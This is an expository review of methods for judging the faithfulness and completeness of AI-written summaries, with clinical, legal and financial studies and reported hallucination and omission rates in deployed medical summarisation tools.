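Most benchmarks define faithfulness by the conjunctive rule, so one unsupported statement fails a summary. But many collect only one label per summary, on the assumption that the annotator checked every statement. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators often go by their overall impression instead, and pass a summary if most of it is right.

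Suppose each sentence gets a 1 if the source supports it and a 0 if not. The conjunctive rule takes the minimum of these scores, while an overall impression is closer to their mean. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67, so an annotator who goes by overall impression may well pass a summary that fails under the rule.

The benchmarks had no usable sentence labels, so the researchers used five fairly small open models as LLM judges to score every sentence. They tested whether the human labels correlated better with the minimum or the mean of each judge's scores. They also looked for summaries that had passed even though all five judges had flagged the same sentence, and reviewed up to 25 of these per benchmark by hand.

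| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fitted better | Correlation for the largest judge (minimum, mean) | Passed summaries with a sentence all five judges flagged | Flagged sentences that reviewers confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39, 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19, 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40, 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
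| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39, 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

One of the confirmed errors was a claim that Barcelona were six points clear in the league, when the article said their manager was six games from winning the title. Others were stray web page text, such as an invitation to click for more football news, which annotators may have decided to ignore.

One objection is that the judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a faithful ten-sentence summary, the minimum sentence score falls from 1 to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.9. The mean could then fit the human labels better even if the annotators had always followed the rule that a summary is faithful only if every sentence is.

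Zhang and colleagues replied by calculating what share of sentences a judge could get wrong before this happened. The threshold was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two benchmarks, labels that followed the rule would fit the minimum better at any error rate below 50%. The researchers then labelled 492 sentences by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Measured against these labels, the judges' error rates ranged from 10.0% to 28.6%, each below the threshold for its benchmark.

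This reply only partly answers the objection. The samples were small, and the paper's table shows uncertainty ranges that cross the threshold for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three of the five on AggreFact-Other, although the paper states that the ranges also lie below the thresholds. The largest judge's error rate on AggreFact-CNN was 12.2%, with a range of 4% to 22%.

The calculation also assumes that unsupported sentences occur independently, but some summaries may be good throughout and others bad throughout. In an extreme case, every summary has two sentences, half of the summaries are entirely faithful, the other half are entirely unfaithful, and a judge gets one sentence in five wrong. Labels that followed the conjunctive rule perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.73 with the mean of the judge's sentence scores and 0.63 with the minimum, so the mean would correlate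 better even if the annotators were not lenient.

The two benchmarks on which the mean won for every judge are also the least informative about people reading summaries. No annotator judged the summaries in HaluEval, which took published reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful versions. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions, and the reviewers discarded 54% of the sentences they sampled from it as fragments or unclear.

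The hand review is better evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing correlations. Multiplying the last two columns of the table suggests that around 2% of the passed summaries in AggreFact-CNN and 4% in DiverSumm contain a real error. These figures are rough because the samples are small, and they are probably underestimates, since all five judges had to flag the same sentence. We can't tell from them whether the annotators missed the errors or noticed them and considered them minor, because the label would be the same either way.

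Labelling every sentence does not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on more than 10,000 sentences that people had labelled individually, splitting each into about five smaller claims. The mean fitted better in all ten comparisons. They reviewed 20 sentences that people had passed but all five judges had faulted, and confirmed an error in nine. One sentence reported "unanimous" support for a resolution when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

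### Summaries with two fair readings

An annotator who missed the invented oxygen level in the clinic summary would presumably correct the label once someone pointed it out. Other disagreements remain even after everyone has read the source carefully. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) propose judging a summary's ambiguity separately, before its faithfulness. They call a summary ambiguous if, given the source, it has more than one correct interpretation and these lead to opposite verdicts.

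The main example is a summary of a news article about Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor. It reports her saying that Europe could no longer completely depend on others "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". A careful reader could take this in two ways. The article supports the sentence if it means she was reacting to Trump's comments on climate change and to Brexit itself, but not if it means Trump had commented on both subjects.

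Professional linguists looked for such cases in 770 sentences from summaries of meetings, and two experts made the final decisions. They classified 131 sentences, or 17%, as ambiguous, and nearly all of them fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Implicit reasoning.** The summary draws an inference that the source doesn't state.
- **Meaning.** A word or sentence structure can be understood in more than one way.
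- **Context.** The summary detaches a statement from its setting or runs separate statements together.

Some of the examples in the paper look more like ordinary errors. In one, the source reports that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in", which a strict annotator would call an invented detail.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower definition and found far fewer cases. Of 2,044 summary sentences, fewer than 1% had two readings that led to different verdicts. One example is the claim that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

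Ding and colleagues put another 9% of the sentences in a separate category because they depended on outside knowledge. One article mentioned that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had worn a green jacket, and the summary said he had won the Masters Tournament. An annotator who knows that the winner receives a green jacket would accept the sentence, but one who doesn't would find no support for it in the article. This kind of disagreement is easier to prevent, because a benchmark's instructions can specify how much outside knowledge annotators may use.

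Carelessness and ambiguity need different remedies. Paying annotators more, adding a second review or providing a list of suspected errors will reduce oversights, but won't settle how to read the ambiguous Merkel sentence. A majority vote would only show which reading occurred to more annotators.

Researchers have to correct careless mistakes before they can tell which statements are ambiguous. When pairs of reviewers examined the 344 doubtful labels for Seo and colleagues, they initially agreed on only 52.4%. The team rechecked 171 of the disagreements to correct such mistakes before deciding which statements were ambiguous.

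Ambiguous sentences also make checkers look less accurate than they are. When Koupaee and colleagues removed these sentences from their test set, the balanced accuracy of a model given a simple prompt rose from 75.6% to 82.6%. The balanced accuracy of their own method, in which several copies of a model debate the verdict, rose from 79.7% to 87.5%.

### How a checker can win by being lenient

Random mistakes in the labels lower every checker's score. Consistent leniency can also change the ranking, because it rewards checkers that make the same mistakes as the annotators. Suppose that in a benchmark of 1,000 summaries, 800 have no errors, 100 have a small error but passed anyway, and 100 have an error that the annotators caught. One checker is perfect. The other accepts everything the annotators passed and rejects 96 of the 100 summaries they failed.

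| Checker | Balanced accuracy by the human labels | Balanced accuracy by correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 94% | 100% |
| Lenient | 98% | 74% |

The lenient checker would rank first on the leaderboard even though it misses more than half of the unfaithful summaries. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude from their results that a high score measures agreement with human behaviour, which may differ from applying the strict definition. They add that models trained on lenient labels may learn to be lenient, but they did not test this.

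The story summaries show how flawed labels can make a checker look better than it is. The best automatic method had a balanced accuracy of 67.1% when judged by the freelancers' sentence labels, almost the same as the experts' 68.7%. When judged by the merged labels, it scored 65.3% and the experts scored 85.8%. This second comparison favours the experts, because the merged labels count every error the experts found as real. Still, anyone who saw only the first pair of figures would have thought the checker was about as good as an expert.

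Rankings have changed in practice too. MiniCheck ranked second of nine checkers on the original labels that Seo and colleagues collected, ahead of OpenAI's much larger o1 model. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous statements, every checker's score rose, but MiniCheck's rose least and it fell to fifth. On the ambiguous statements alone, scored by their original labels, MiniCheck came first with an F1 of 30.9, compared with 9.4 for o1. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found these statements, which was by looking for labels that differed from other large language models' verdicts. Many of the corrected labels had also been too harsh, so leniency alone does not explain MiniCheck's original rank. However, MiniCheck had benefited from matching labels that were later corrected or removed.

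A benchmark can avoid human verdicts by planting known errors in summaries, as HaluEval does, but someone still has to check that the original summaries are faithful. HaluEval assumed that they were. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 27 suspicious sentences from those originals and found that 24 were unsupported.

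## Methods that look for what is missing

A claim checker tests only the statements in a summary, so it can't detect facts the summary leaves out. An omission detector goes through the source piece by piece and flags content as a possible omission if it is important and the summary doesn't cover it.

An overall grade from an LLM judge is simpler to obtain but too coarse to reveal one missing sentence. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, tested whether incomplete summaries score lower by rebuilding human-written summaries of scientific papers one sentence at a time. Grades from one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, tended to rise as sentences were added, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.58, but at most 13% of the individual additions raised the grade. A smaller judge, Prometheus-7B, failed the test on every quality it graded. Most detectors instead make the two decisions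 separately, and they differ mainly in how they decide what is salient.

### Lists of key facts

An evaluator can list what a good summary should contain and then check the summary for each item. For *UniSumEval*, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo draft a list of key facts for each document, and three other models voted to remove some of them. This left an average of 8 facts for short documents and 14 for long ones. Online workers then judged whether each fact was significant, correct and relevant, and kept 2,509 of the 2,673 facts.

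The workers' agreement on these judgements was 0.88 by Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but more reliable when most labels fall into one category. People who pick important sentences for themselves agree far less, but the workers had an easier task because they only had to judge the facts on a list. They couldn't add facts, so if no model had proposed the penicillin reaction, nobody would have voted on it.

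Workers also matched the key facts to summary sentences, but their agreement on these matches (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged only 0.58, ranging from 0.80 for lifestyle articles to 0.41 for medical papers. So people given the same key facts can still disagree about which ones a summary covers.

*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to automate the matching of key facts to summary sentences. The model marks whether each fact can be inferred from the summary and gives the line numbers of the sentences that express it. FineSurE's completeness score, like UniSumEval's, is the share of key facts that the summary expresses.

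According to *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), FineSurE uses a human-written list of facts when one exists and otherwise has a language model write the list. The choice of list can change the score substantially. The clinic summary fully states six of the note's ten facts, so it scores 0.60 against a list of all ten. If the list leaves out the metformin, the smoking and the exact temperature, the summary scores 6/7, or 0.86. If the list also leaves out the penicillin, the summary scores 1. A list could easily omit the same facts as the summary when a language model writes both, because models tend to drop the same content.

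Readers also need different things from the same document, so a single list may not suit all of them. Cachola and colleagues tried a measure that gives a language model the reader's role, field and question. The model lists what that person would need from the document, and the score is the share of those needs that the summary meets. To compare automatic scores with real preferences, the team recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who asked questions from their own work and chose between summaries of the papers that a search returned. The team deliberately did not measure agreement between volunteers, since people with different backgrounds should want different summaries. Both traditional metrics and LLM judges matched the volunteers' choices poorly.

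### A language model as the judge of importance

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, skip the list and have a language model judge every sentence of the source. GPT-5-mini rates each sentence as essential, relevant or not relevant, and separately as covered, partly covered or omitted. It does this five times, and the system averages the ratings into scores from 0 to 1. CARE then shows a sentence to the clinician if

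importance ≥ τ and 1 − coverage ≥ γ

To choose the thresholds τ and γ, the researchers used documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, had already labelled the omissions. For each document they calculated

loss = omissions that CARE fails to show ÷ all omissions

They tested pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from lenient to strict. They stopped at the first pair for which they could not be 95% confident that the average loss would stay below 15%. Of the pairs that passed, they used the one that showed clinicians the fewest sentences.

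The importance and coverage thresholds had to be chosen together, because a detector can lose an omission at either step. Setting the importance threshold first and then adding a coverage threshold without recalculating raised the loss to between 19% and 50%.

On new documents from five medical collections, CARE showed 89% to 92% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. To do this, it showed the clinician 29% of the source sentences for conversations between doctors and patients, and 62% to 72% for three collections of longer documents. In one of these three, a set of hospital discharge records, it showed an average of 236 sentences per patient, and a clinician who has to reread two thirds of the chart gains little from a summary.

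Most of the sentences CARE shows are probably false alarms. GPT-5 labelled about 17 omissions per record in a sample of 16 hospital records, while CARE showed about 71 sentences per record across the collection the sample came from. By that rough estimate, about one in five of the sentences shown was a real omission.

The 15% limit also applies only to omissions as GPT-5 defines them, and GPT-5 judged importance using one human-written summary as a guide. Two clinicians labelled a sample of the same documents themselves. With the same settings, CARE's loss on the doctor–patient conversations was 6.7% by one clinician's labels, within the limit, and 21.0% by the other's, above it. Both figures are imprecise because the sample had only 15 conversations.

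Bedi and colleagues also ran a small trial in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's help. Unaided, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With CARE, either the clinician or the software marked 79.0%, though this includes every omission the software correctly flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% with CARE, and that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Reviews with CARE took no longer. When the researchers used a model to relabel the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without CARE.

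### Learning importance from past summaries

Clinicians have summarized hospital stays for decades, and each summary records what its writer chose to include. Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to learn from those choices. The records came from 5,000 internal medicine admissions to one academic medical center. The method works in four steps:

1. GPT-5-mini compares each sentence of the notes with the clinician's own summary of the stay. It labels how fully the summary covers the sentence, from 0 (absent) to 2 (directly stated).
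2. A much smaller language model learns to estimate a sentence's salience, meaning the probability of a label above 0, from the notes alone. It uses the sentence's wording, its position, how often it recurs and what the rest of the record contains.
3. For a new patient, the trained model ranks all the sentences and keeps the top 100.
4. An LLM judge checks whether the AI summary covers each of the 100, and the uncovered ones become the candidate omissions.

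Labelling the past records cost $678 and is done only once. After that, only step 4 needs a large language model, and it always involves 100 checks, however long the record is. Screening one summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents, depending on the model. It cost about six times as much when a language model also judged the importance of every sentence.

OmitEHR checks only the top 100 sentences in each record, which leaves many salient ones unchecked. The average test record had about 595 sentences, and GPT-5-mini had labelled about 219 of them 1 or 2, so most of those could not fit in the top 100. On average across records, the top 100 included 52% of the salient sentences.

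It is unclear whether the trained OmitEHR model ranks sentences better than a large language model. Measured against GPT-5-mini's labels, OmitEHR's AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.806 when GPT-5-mini ranked the sentences without seeing the clinician's summary. But those labels are imperfect. Two clinicians who labelled 300 sentences agreed more with each other (weighted kappa 0.65) than with GPT-5-mini (0.45 and 0.41). Measured against the clinicians' labels, GPT-5-mini's ranking had an AUROC of 0.857 and OmitEHR's had 0.820, a difference that could be due to chance.

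In a blinded review, OmitEHR did much better than a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to score importance. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 admissions, and two board-certified clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from each method.

| | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
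| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Agreement between the clinicians (kappa) | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The gap may arise because GPT-5-mini and the summarizer tend to select similar content. A sentence becomes a candidate only if the detector rates it highly and the summary lacks it. If the two models' selections overlap, the summary will already include most of the sentences that GPT-5-mini rightly rates highly, so a larger share of the remaining candidates will be its mistakes. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation. The gap also depended on how many candidates the clinicians read. When only the highest-ranked candidate for each admission was counted, at least one clinician confirmed 48% of OmitEHR's candidates and 52% of the LLM pipeline's.

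The review probably overstates how often both methods were right. A language model had written a short background note on each candidate, which may have made some seem more important. The researchers also included no decoys, such as trivial sentences or facts that the summary already covered, so they couldn't estimate how often the clinicians would confirm a false omission.

### How far clinicians agree about omissions

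OmitEHR found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary when one clinician's judgment was enough to count an omission, and 2.8 when both clinicians had to agree. Both counts used the same summaries and candidate omissions, so the difference comes only from the counting rule.

The clinicians disagreed mostly about importance. OmitEHR proposed 179 candidate omissions that at least one clinician rejected. Clinicians called 146 of these clinically unimportant and said the summary already covered 66, with some candidates receiving both objections.

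The labels Bedi and colleagues collected allow a similar count. Their two clinicians went through every sentence of the source instead of a list of candidates.

| Study | Material | Omissions marked by at least one clinician | Marked by both | Share marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 16 hospital records | 301 | 222 | 74% |
| Bedi and colleagues | 15 doctor–patient conversations | 37 | 21 | 57% |
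| Lin and colleagues | OmitEHR's candidates | 141 | 71 | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues | LLM pipeline's candidates | 83 | 17 | 20% |

The two studies used different records and instructions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The top row shows that clinicians can agree fairly well, though even there a quarter of the omissions depended on one person's judgement.

Adding reviewers would not produce a definitive count of omissions. Each new reviewer can only increase the number confirmed by at least one person and can only reduce the number confirmed by everyone. An omission rate therefore means little unless the study also reports how many people judged each case and how many had to agree.

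### Blind spots in past summaries

OmitEHR predicts what clinicians include, which may differ from what they ought to include. If a hospital's doctors routinely fail to mention a certain kind of fact, the model will learn to treat such facts as unimportant and will not flag an AI summary that leaves them out.

Suppose, as in the pyramid example, that one doctor in four would mention the penicillin reaction. A model that learned this perfectly would give the fact a salience of 0.25. In a record with more than 200 salient sentences, the fact would probably fall outside the top 100, so the coverage check would not look for it. Weighting facts by how many human summaries mention them has the same weakness. With either method, collecting more summaries corrects for individual lapses but not for an omission that most doctors make.

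Doctors may also have a good reason to leave a fact out of the model's training text. OmitEHR trained on one section of the discharge summary, the narrative of the hospital stay. If the hospital's form has a separate box for allergies, doctors have little need to repeat them in the narrative. The model could then learn to rate allergies as unimportant, even when it checks an AI summary that has no such box.

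Lin and colleagues acknowledge that past summaries may omit important information. Their review could not show how much this matters, because the clinicians judged only the candidates that OmitEHR had ranked highly. To find what OmitEHR had missed, the clinicians would have had to read the full records, and the researchers did not have the resources for that.

### Content that a document's form requires

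In some fields, convention partly determines what matters. A legal opinion, for example, sets out an issue, gives reasons and reaches a conclusion, and a summary that lacks any of these is incomplete. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) uses these argument roles as its standard of importance. Annotators had labelled the roles in 1,049 legal opinions. The labelled sentences made up 7.7% of the opinions, but sentences with these roles made up 66.5% of the human-written summaries.

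To score a summary, a language model splits each salient argument into atomic facts. An LLM judge then decides whether the summary states each fact correctly, misstates it or leaves it out.

role score = facts the summary states correctly ÷ all facts in that role

summary score = average of the role scores

In one example, a court refused to cancel a search warrant. The summary mentioned the warrant but left out that the police were looking for weapons and that the case involved an attempted robbery, so it covered one of the three facts in the issue. It also covered one of three facts in the reasons and all of the conclusion, which gave it a score of (0.33 + 0.33 + 1)/3, or 0.56. The role scores show that the summary reported the outcome but left out most of the grounds for it.

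Elaraby and Litman tested eight small open models. The best scored 0.73 on the full set of opinions, compared with 0.98 for the human-written summaries. Larger models may well do better.

Elaraby and Litman also compared ARC with the judgements of two legal experts, who had rated the coverage of 90 summaries on a four-point scale. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.46 (weighted kappa). After dropping three summaries on which the experts differed by more than a point, Elaraby and Litman found a correlation of 0.47 (Kendall's tau) between ARC and the experts' average rating. ROUGE-1, which just counts shared words, reached 0.39 when it compared the summaries with the same salient arguments. This suggests that much of ARC's success comes from having the right list of arguments.

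Roles are less useful when they apply to most of the text. In a set of 40 computer graphics papers, 74% of the sentences contained a claim or supporting data. That was too many to treat as essential, so Elaraby and Litman kept only those that human annotators had also given the top rating for relevance to a summary.

A hospital could apply the same idea by requiring every summary to state the patient's allergies. That rule would catch the missing penicillin reaction even if most doctors would not have mentioned it, but it would miss any danger that nobody thought to put on the form.

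### The effect on a later decision

A fact can also count as important because leaving it out would change what somebody does. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to summaries of what patients tell their doctors. GPT-4 extracts the facts from the conversation, identifies those missing from the summary and proposes up to ten possible diagnoses. It then sorts the facts by how much the list of diagnoses depends on them. The penalty for a missing fact is 1 point if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.

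One patient, Stephanie, had been tired and dizzy for months. The summary of her visit left out five facts:

| Missing fact | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Her hemoglobin is low | 1 |
| Her heart function is slightly reduced | 0.5 |
| She has no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat | 0.1 |
| She travelled to Vermont to explore the mountains | 0.1 |
| She ate two cheeseburgers on the way | 0.1 |

More than half of the 1.8 total comes from the hemoglobin result, which could explain her tiredness. A plain count would give that result and the cheeseburgers equal weight.

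These penalties favour the most likely diagnoses, so a fact that points to a rare one could get a low score. Schumacher and colleagues therefore add a second score for uniqueness. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason, and each fact in a group of n scores 1/n. If fever, chills and headache all suggest inflammation, each scores 1/3, because a doctor who reads about only two of them will still suspect inflammation. If eating lettuce is the only fact that suggests a *Listeria* infection, it scores 1. The final penalty for a missing fact is the higher of its two scores.

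Three doctors reviewed 330 of GPT-4's judgements. They judged whether a fact was missing without seeing GPT-4's answer, and agreed with it 80% of the time. They agreed with its importance ratings 89.3% of the time, but this figure is probably inflated because they could see each rating and had to change it if they disagreed.

MED-OMIT measures importance for diagnosis only. The penicillin reaction in the clinic note doesn't help explain a cough and fever, so the penalty for omitting it would probably be 0.1, the same as for omitting the cheeseburgers. But the reaction matters when the doctor chooses a drug. Evaluators who define a fact's importance by its effect on a decision therefore have to choose the decision first.

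Researchers can also test a whole summary by comparing the decisions of people or models who read it with those of others who read the source. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using 300 company filings and 297 earnings calls. GPT-5.4-mini cut each document to about 4% or 5% of its length. Two other language models then read either the source or the summary and rated the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish.

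For the filings, the judgement changed in 31.5% of cases. Some of this was noise, since the judgement also changed in 7.0% of cases when the models read the original a second time. For earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the facts that put them in context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting bad news. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context back in cases where the judgement had changed, this restored the original judgement 37% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of routine or random facts. Asking the summarizer to keep the context each point needed, in the same space, lowered the share of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%.

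A test like this can detect harm from a summary in which every sentence is true, without anyone having to rate the importance of individual facts. But the readers here were two fairly small language models, and human investors may respond to different details. The judgement based on the full filing may also be wrong, so a changed judgement isn't always a worse one. Nor does an unchanged judgement prove that a summary is complete, since a doctor booking the repeat X-ray would make the same decision with or without the line about penicillin.

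### Deciding whether the summary covers a fact

After a detector identifies an important fact, it must check whether the summary includes it. Partial matches cause most of the difficulty. In one MED-OMIT test case, a patient reported dizziness and light-headedness, but the summary mentioned only light-headedness. GPT-4 and two doctors counted the fact as missing, while a third doctor counted it as partly included.

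Most detectors make this decision by asking a language model. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi and colleagues instead change the source and measure the effect on the summary's probability. A language model can assign a probability to each word of a text, given what comes before it. A summary that mentions doxycycline should be less probable after a note that says the doctor prescribed azithromycin. If the summary never mentions the patient's allergy, changing "penicillin" to "latex" in the note should make little difference.

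The method has four steps:

1. Choose a fact in the source.
2. Replace it with a plausible alternative and leave everything else alone.
3. Calculate the average log-probability of the summary's words after the original source and after the altered one.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. A large drop suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a small one suggests an omission.

In symbols, with S for the summary, X for the source and X′ for the altered source:

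drop = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per word (strictly, per token, the short pieces of text that models process). A fuller version averages the drop over up to three alternatives, so that the result depends less on any one of them.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The two summaries in each pair differed only in whether they kept a particular fact. In one pair, the original summary said that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, and the altered version replaced the figure with "a large share". The researchers then changed "three quarters" in the transcript to two thirds, one half and one third in turn. As expected, these changes lowered the probability of the original summary more than that of the vaguer one.

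Across four open models, the AUROC for telling the two kinds of summary apart was between 0.76 and 0.83. The best comparison method, an entailment model that read only the fact and the summary, scored 0.64. Several control tests helped to show what the method was measuring:

| Change to the source | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Replace the chosen fact with one alternative | 0.71 to 0.78 |
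| Delete the chosen fact | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Make a replacement meant for a different example | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Delete an unrelated passage | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| Replace the chosen fact, then subtract the effect of rewording it | 0.59 to 0.62 |

The method responds to the chosen fact, since changing other parts of the source gives results close to chance. Deleting the fact works as well as replacing it with an invented alternative.

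The last row shows a serious weakness. Paraphrasing the source without changing its meaning often changed a summary's probability, though it should not affect whether the summary covers a fact. In one case, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source correctly separated the two summaries, but replacing it with the synonym "straightforward" reversed their order. After the researchers subtracted the average effect of such paraphrases, the AUROC fell to about 0.6, slightly below the entailment model's 0.64. The comparison is not exact because four pairs had no usable paraphrase. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from detecting shared wording, which an entailment model could do without altering the source.

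The test set is also small and artificial. An automatic audit found faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, though removing those pairs hardly changed the results. In the paper's printed examples, the "omitted" version usually replaces a precise detail with a vague one, such as "several years" for "six years", whereas real summaries often drop a fact altogether. The method also needs the probability of every word in the summary, which not every commercial service provides.

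COVERAGE-TRACE requires the important fact to be chosen beforehand, and Karkehabadi and colleagues explicitly leave that choice outside its scope. To use it on the clinic summary, someone would first have to pick out the line about penicillin. They could then look for penicillin in the summary's four sentences without using COVERAGE-TRACE.

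## Error rates found in real documents and deployed systems

Several teams have counted errors in summaries of real patient charts and asylum interviews. Some of those summaries came from software already in daily use. The published error rates range from about 3% to 64%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the teams looked for errors and what they counted as one.

### Emergency visits summarized by GPT-4

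The most detailed count of errors is by Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They randomly selected 100 adult visits from the University of California, San Francisco's emergency records for 2012 to 2023, excluding patients who were then admitted to the hospital and notes too long for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 each turned the doctor's note from every visit, typically about 800 words, into a discharge summary. The researchers instructed both models to add nothing that wasn't in the note.

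Two trainee emergency doctors independently compared each summary with its note. They settled disagreements by discussion or asked a senior colleague to decide. They looked for three kinds of error:

- **Inaccuracy.** The summary contradicts the note or misreports a fact in it.
- **Hallucination.** The summary supplies information that the note doesn't contain, so there is no correct version to compare it with.
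- **Omission.** The summary leaves out something the reviewer considered relevant.

| Share of summaries with | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

Many other researchers would call the errors in the first two rows hallucinations. GPT-4 made far fewer of these errors than GPT-3.5-turbo but left out relevant information almost as often. Its summaries were much shorter (a median of 235 words against about 370), which may be part of the reason.

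GPT-4's hallucination rate is partly an artefact of the data. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and GPT-4 sometimes filled in the blanks, in one case with "headache". These insertions account for 15 of its 48 hallucinations. Without them, the share of summaries with a hallucination would fall from 42% to between 27% and 33%, depending on how many of the affected summaries also contained other hallucinations. A hospital that ran the model on its own complete notes would not have this problem.

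Most of the other inventions were things that discharge summaries usually contain. GPT-4 made up appointments with specialists 11 times and advice about when to return to the emergency department 7 times. The most common omissions were abnormal findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur, followed by scan results. One summary left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose.

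The reviewers had no list of required facts, so each omission they marked reflects a doctor's opinion of what was relevant. Before any discussion, they agreed about omissions 91.9% of the time, slightly less often than about hallucinations (93.6%) or inaccuracies (95.8%). These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

A senior emergency physician then scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, below the score of 1 for inconvenience or mild distress. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level for potential permanent harm. Two were omissions, of a stroke alert and an eye pressure reading. The third was a hallucination that scored 6. GPT-4's summary for a migraine patient's next doctor gave the diagnosis as vertigo, "likely due to a stroke". This hallucination also filled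 a gap in the notes, so with complete notes the two omissions might have been the only errors at this level. But the scores are one physician's opinion, and the researchers added this analysis after the main study.

### Chart summaries in hospital software

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl and colleagues (2026) collected 147 written comments from ten physicians about summaries produced inside their patient record software. Most of the feedback was positive. Lin and colleagues, who identify the software as Epic's, report totals of 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

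The nine-to-one ratio differs greatly from the near equality in the emergency department study. The physicians commented in their own words, and a doctor who knows a patient may notice at once that a major diagnosis is missing. A plausible invented detail is easier to overlook unless the doctor goes back to the chart. Both totals are therefore best read as minimums, and the true number of hallucinations could be much higher.

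The two studies also label errors differently. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". Kahl and colleagues called this a hallucination. Under the emergency department study's definitions, it would be an inaccuracy because the chart contained the correct word. This one-word error could lead a doctor to treat the patient too aggressively.

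A larger evaluation used software to find the errors. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted it as a preprint on medRxiv in August 2026, and Yesil Science's company blog post *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. The researchers studied 706 summaries that an Epic tool had produced for 445 patient encounters in a group of seven hospitals. They used 35 of the summaries to develop and validate an automatic detector that split each summary into atomic claims and checked them. In the other 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims.

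Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts, but that figure depends on the detector's accuracy. The researchers checked the detector against a physician on only five summaries, containing 295 claims, and the two agreed on 96.95% of them. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because if about 12% of claims are wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with the physician 88% of the time. The two disagreed on nine claims, or about 3%. If all such disagreements were false alarms, the true hallucination rate would be about 9%, and if all were missed errors, it would be about 15%.

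On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. The blog post cites this as evidence that the tool ignored most of the record. The figure is a reason to look for omissions, but it doesn't measure them, because hospital notes repeat a great deal and a small, well-chosen share might contain most of what matters. To measure omissions, someone would have to check the unused notes for important facts missing from the summary.

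The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair generated by the tool from the same case. The two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of the pairs. Two doctors who open the same chart could therefore read different accounts of the patient, and a hospital that checked one summary would learn little about the other.

The figures above don't compare the software with doctors, but a study led by NYU Langone Health in New York did so on 100 general medicine admissions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Trainee doctors changed a smaller share of the text in drafts by Epic's AI tool than in drafts by physicians. But the senior physicians who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. A hospital that judged the drafts by how much its doctors edited them would therefore have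 wrongly rated the AI drafts as better.

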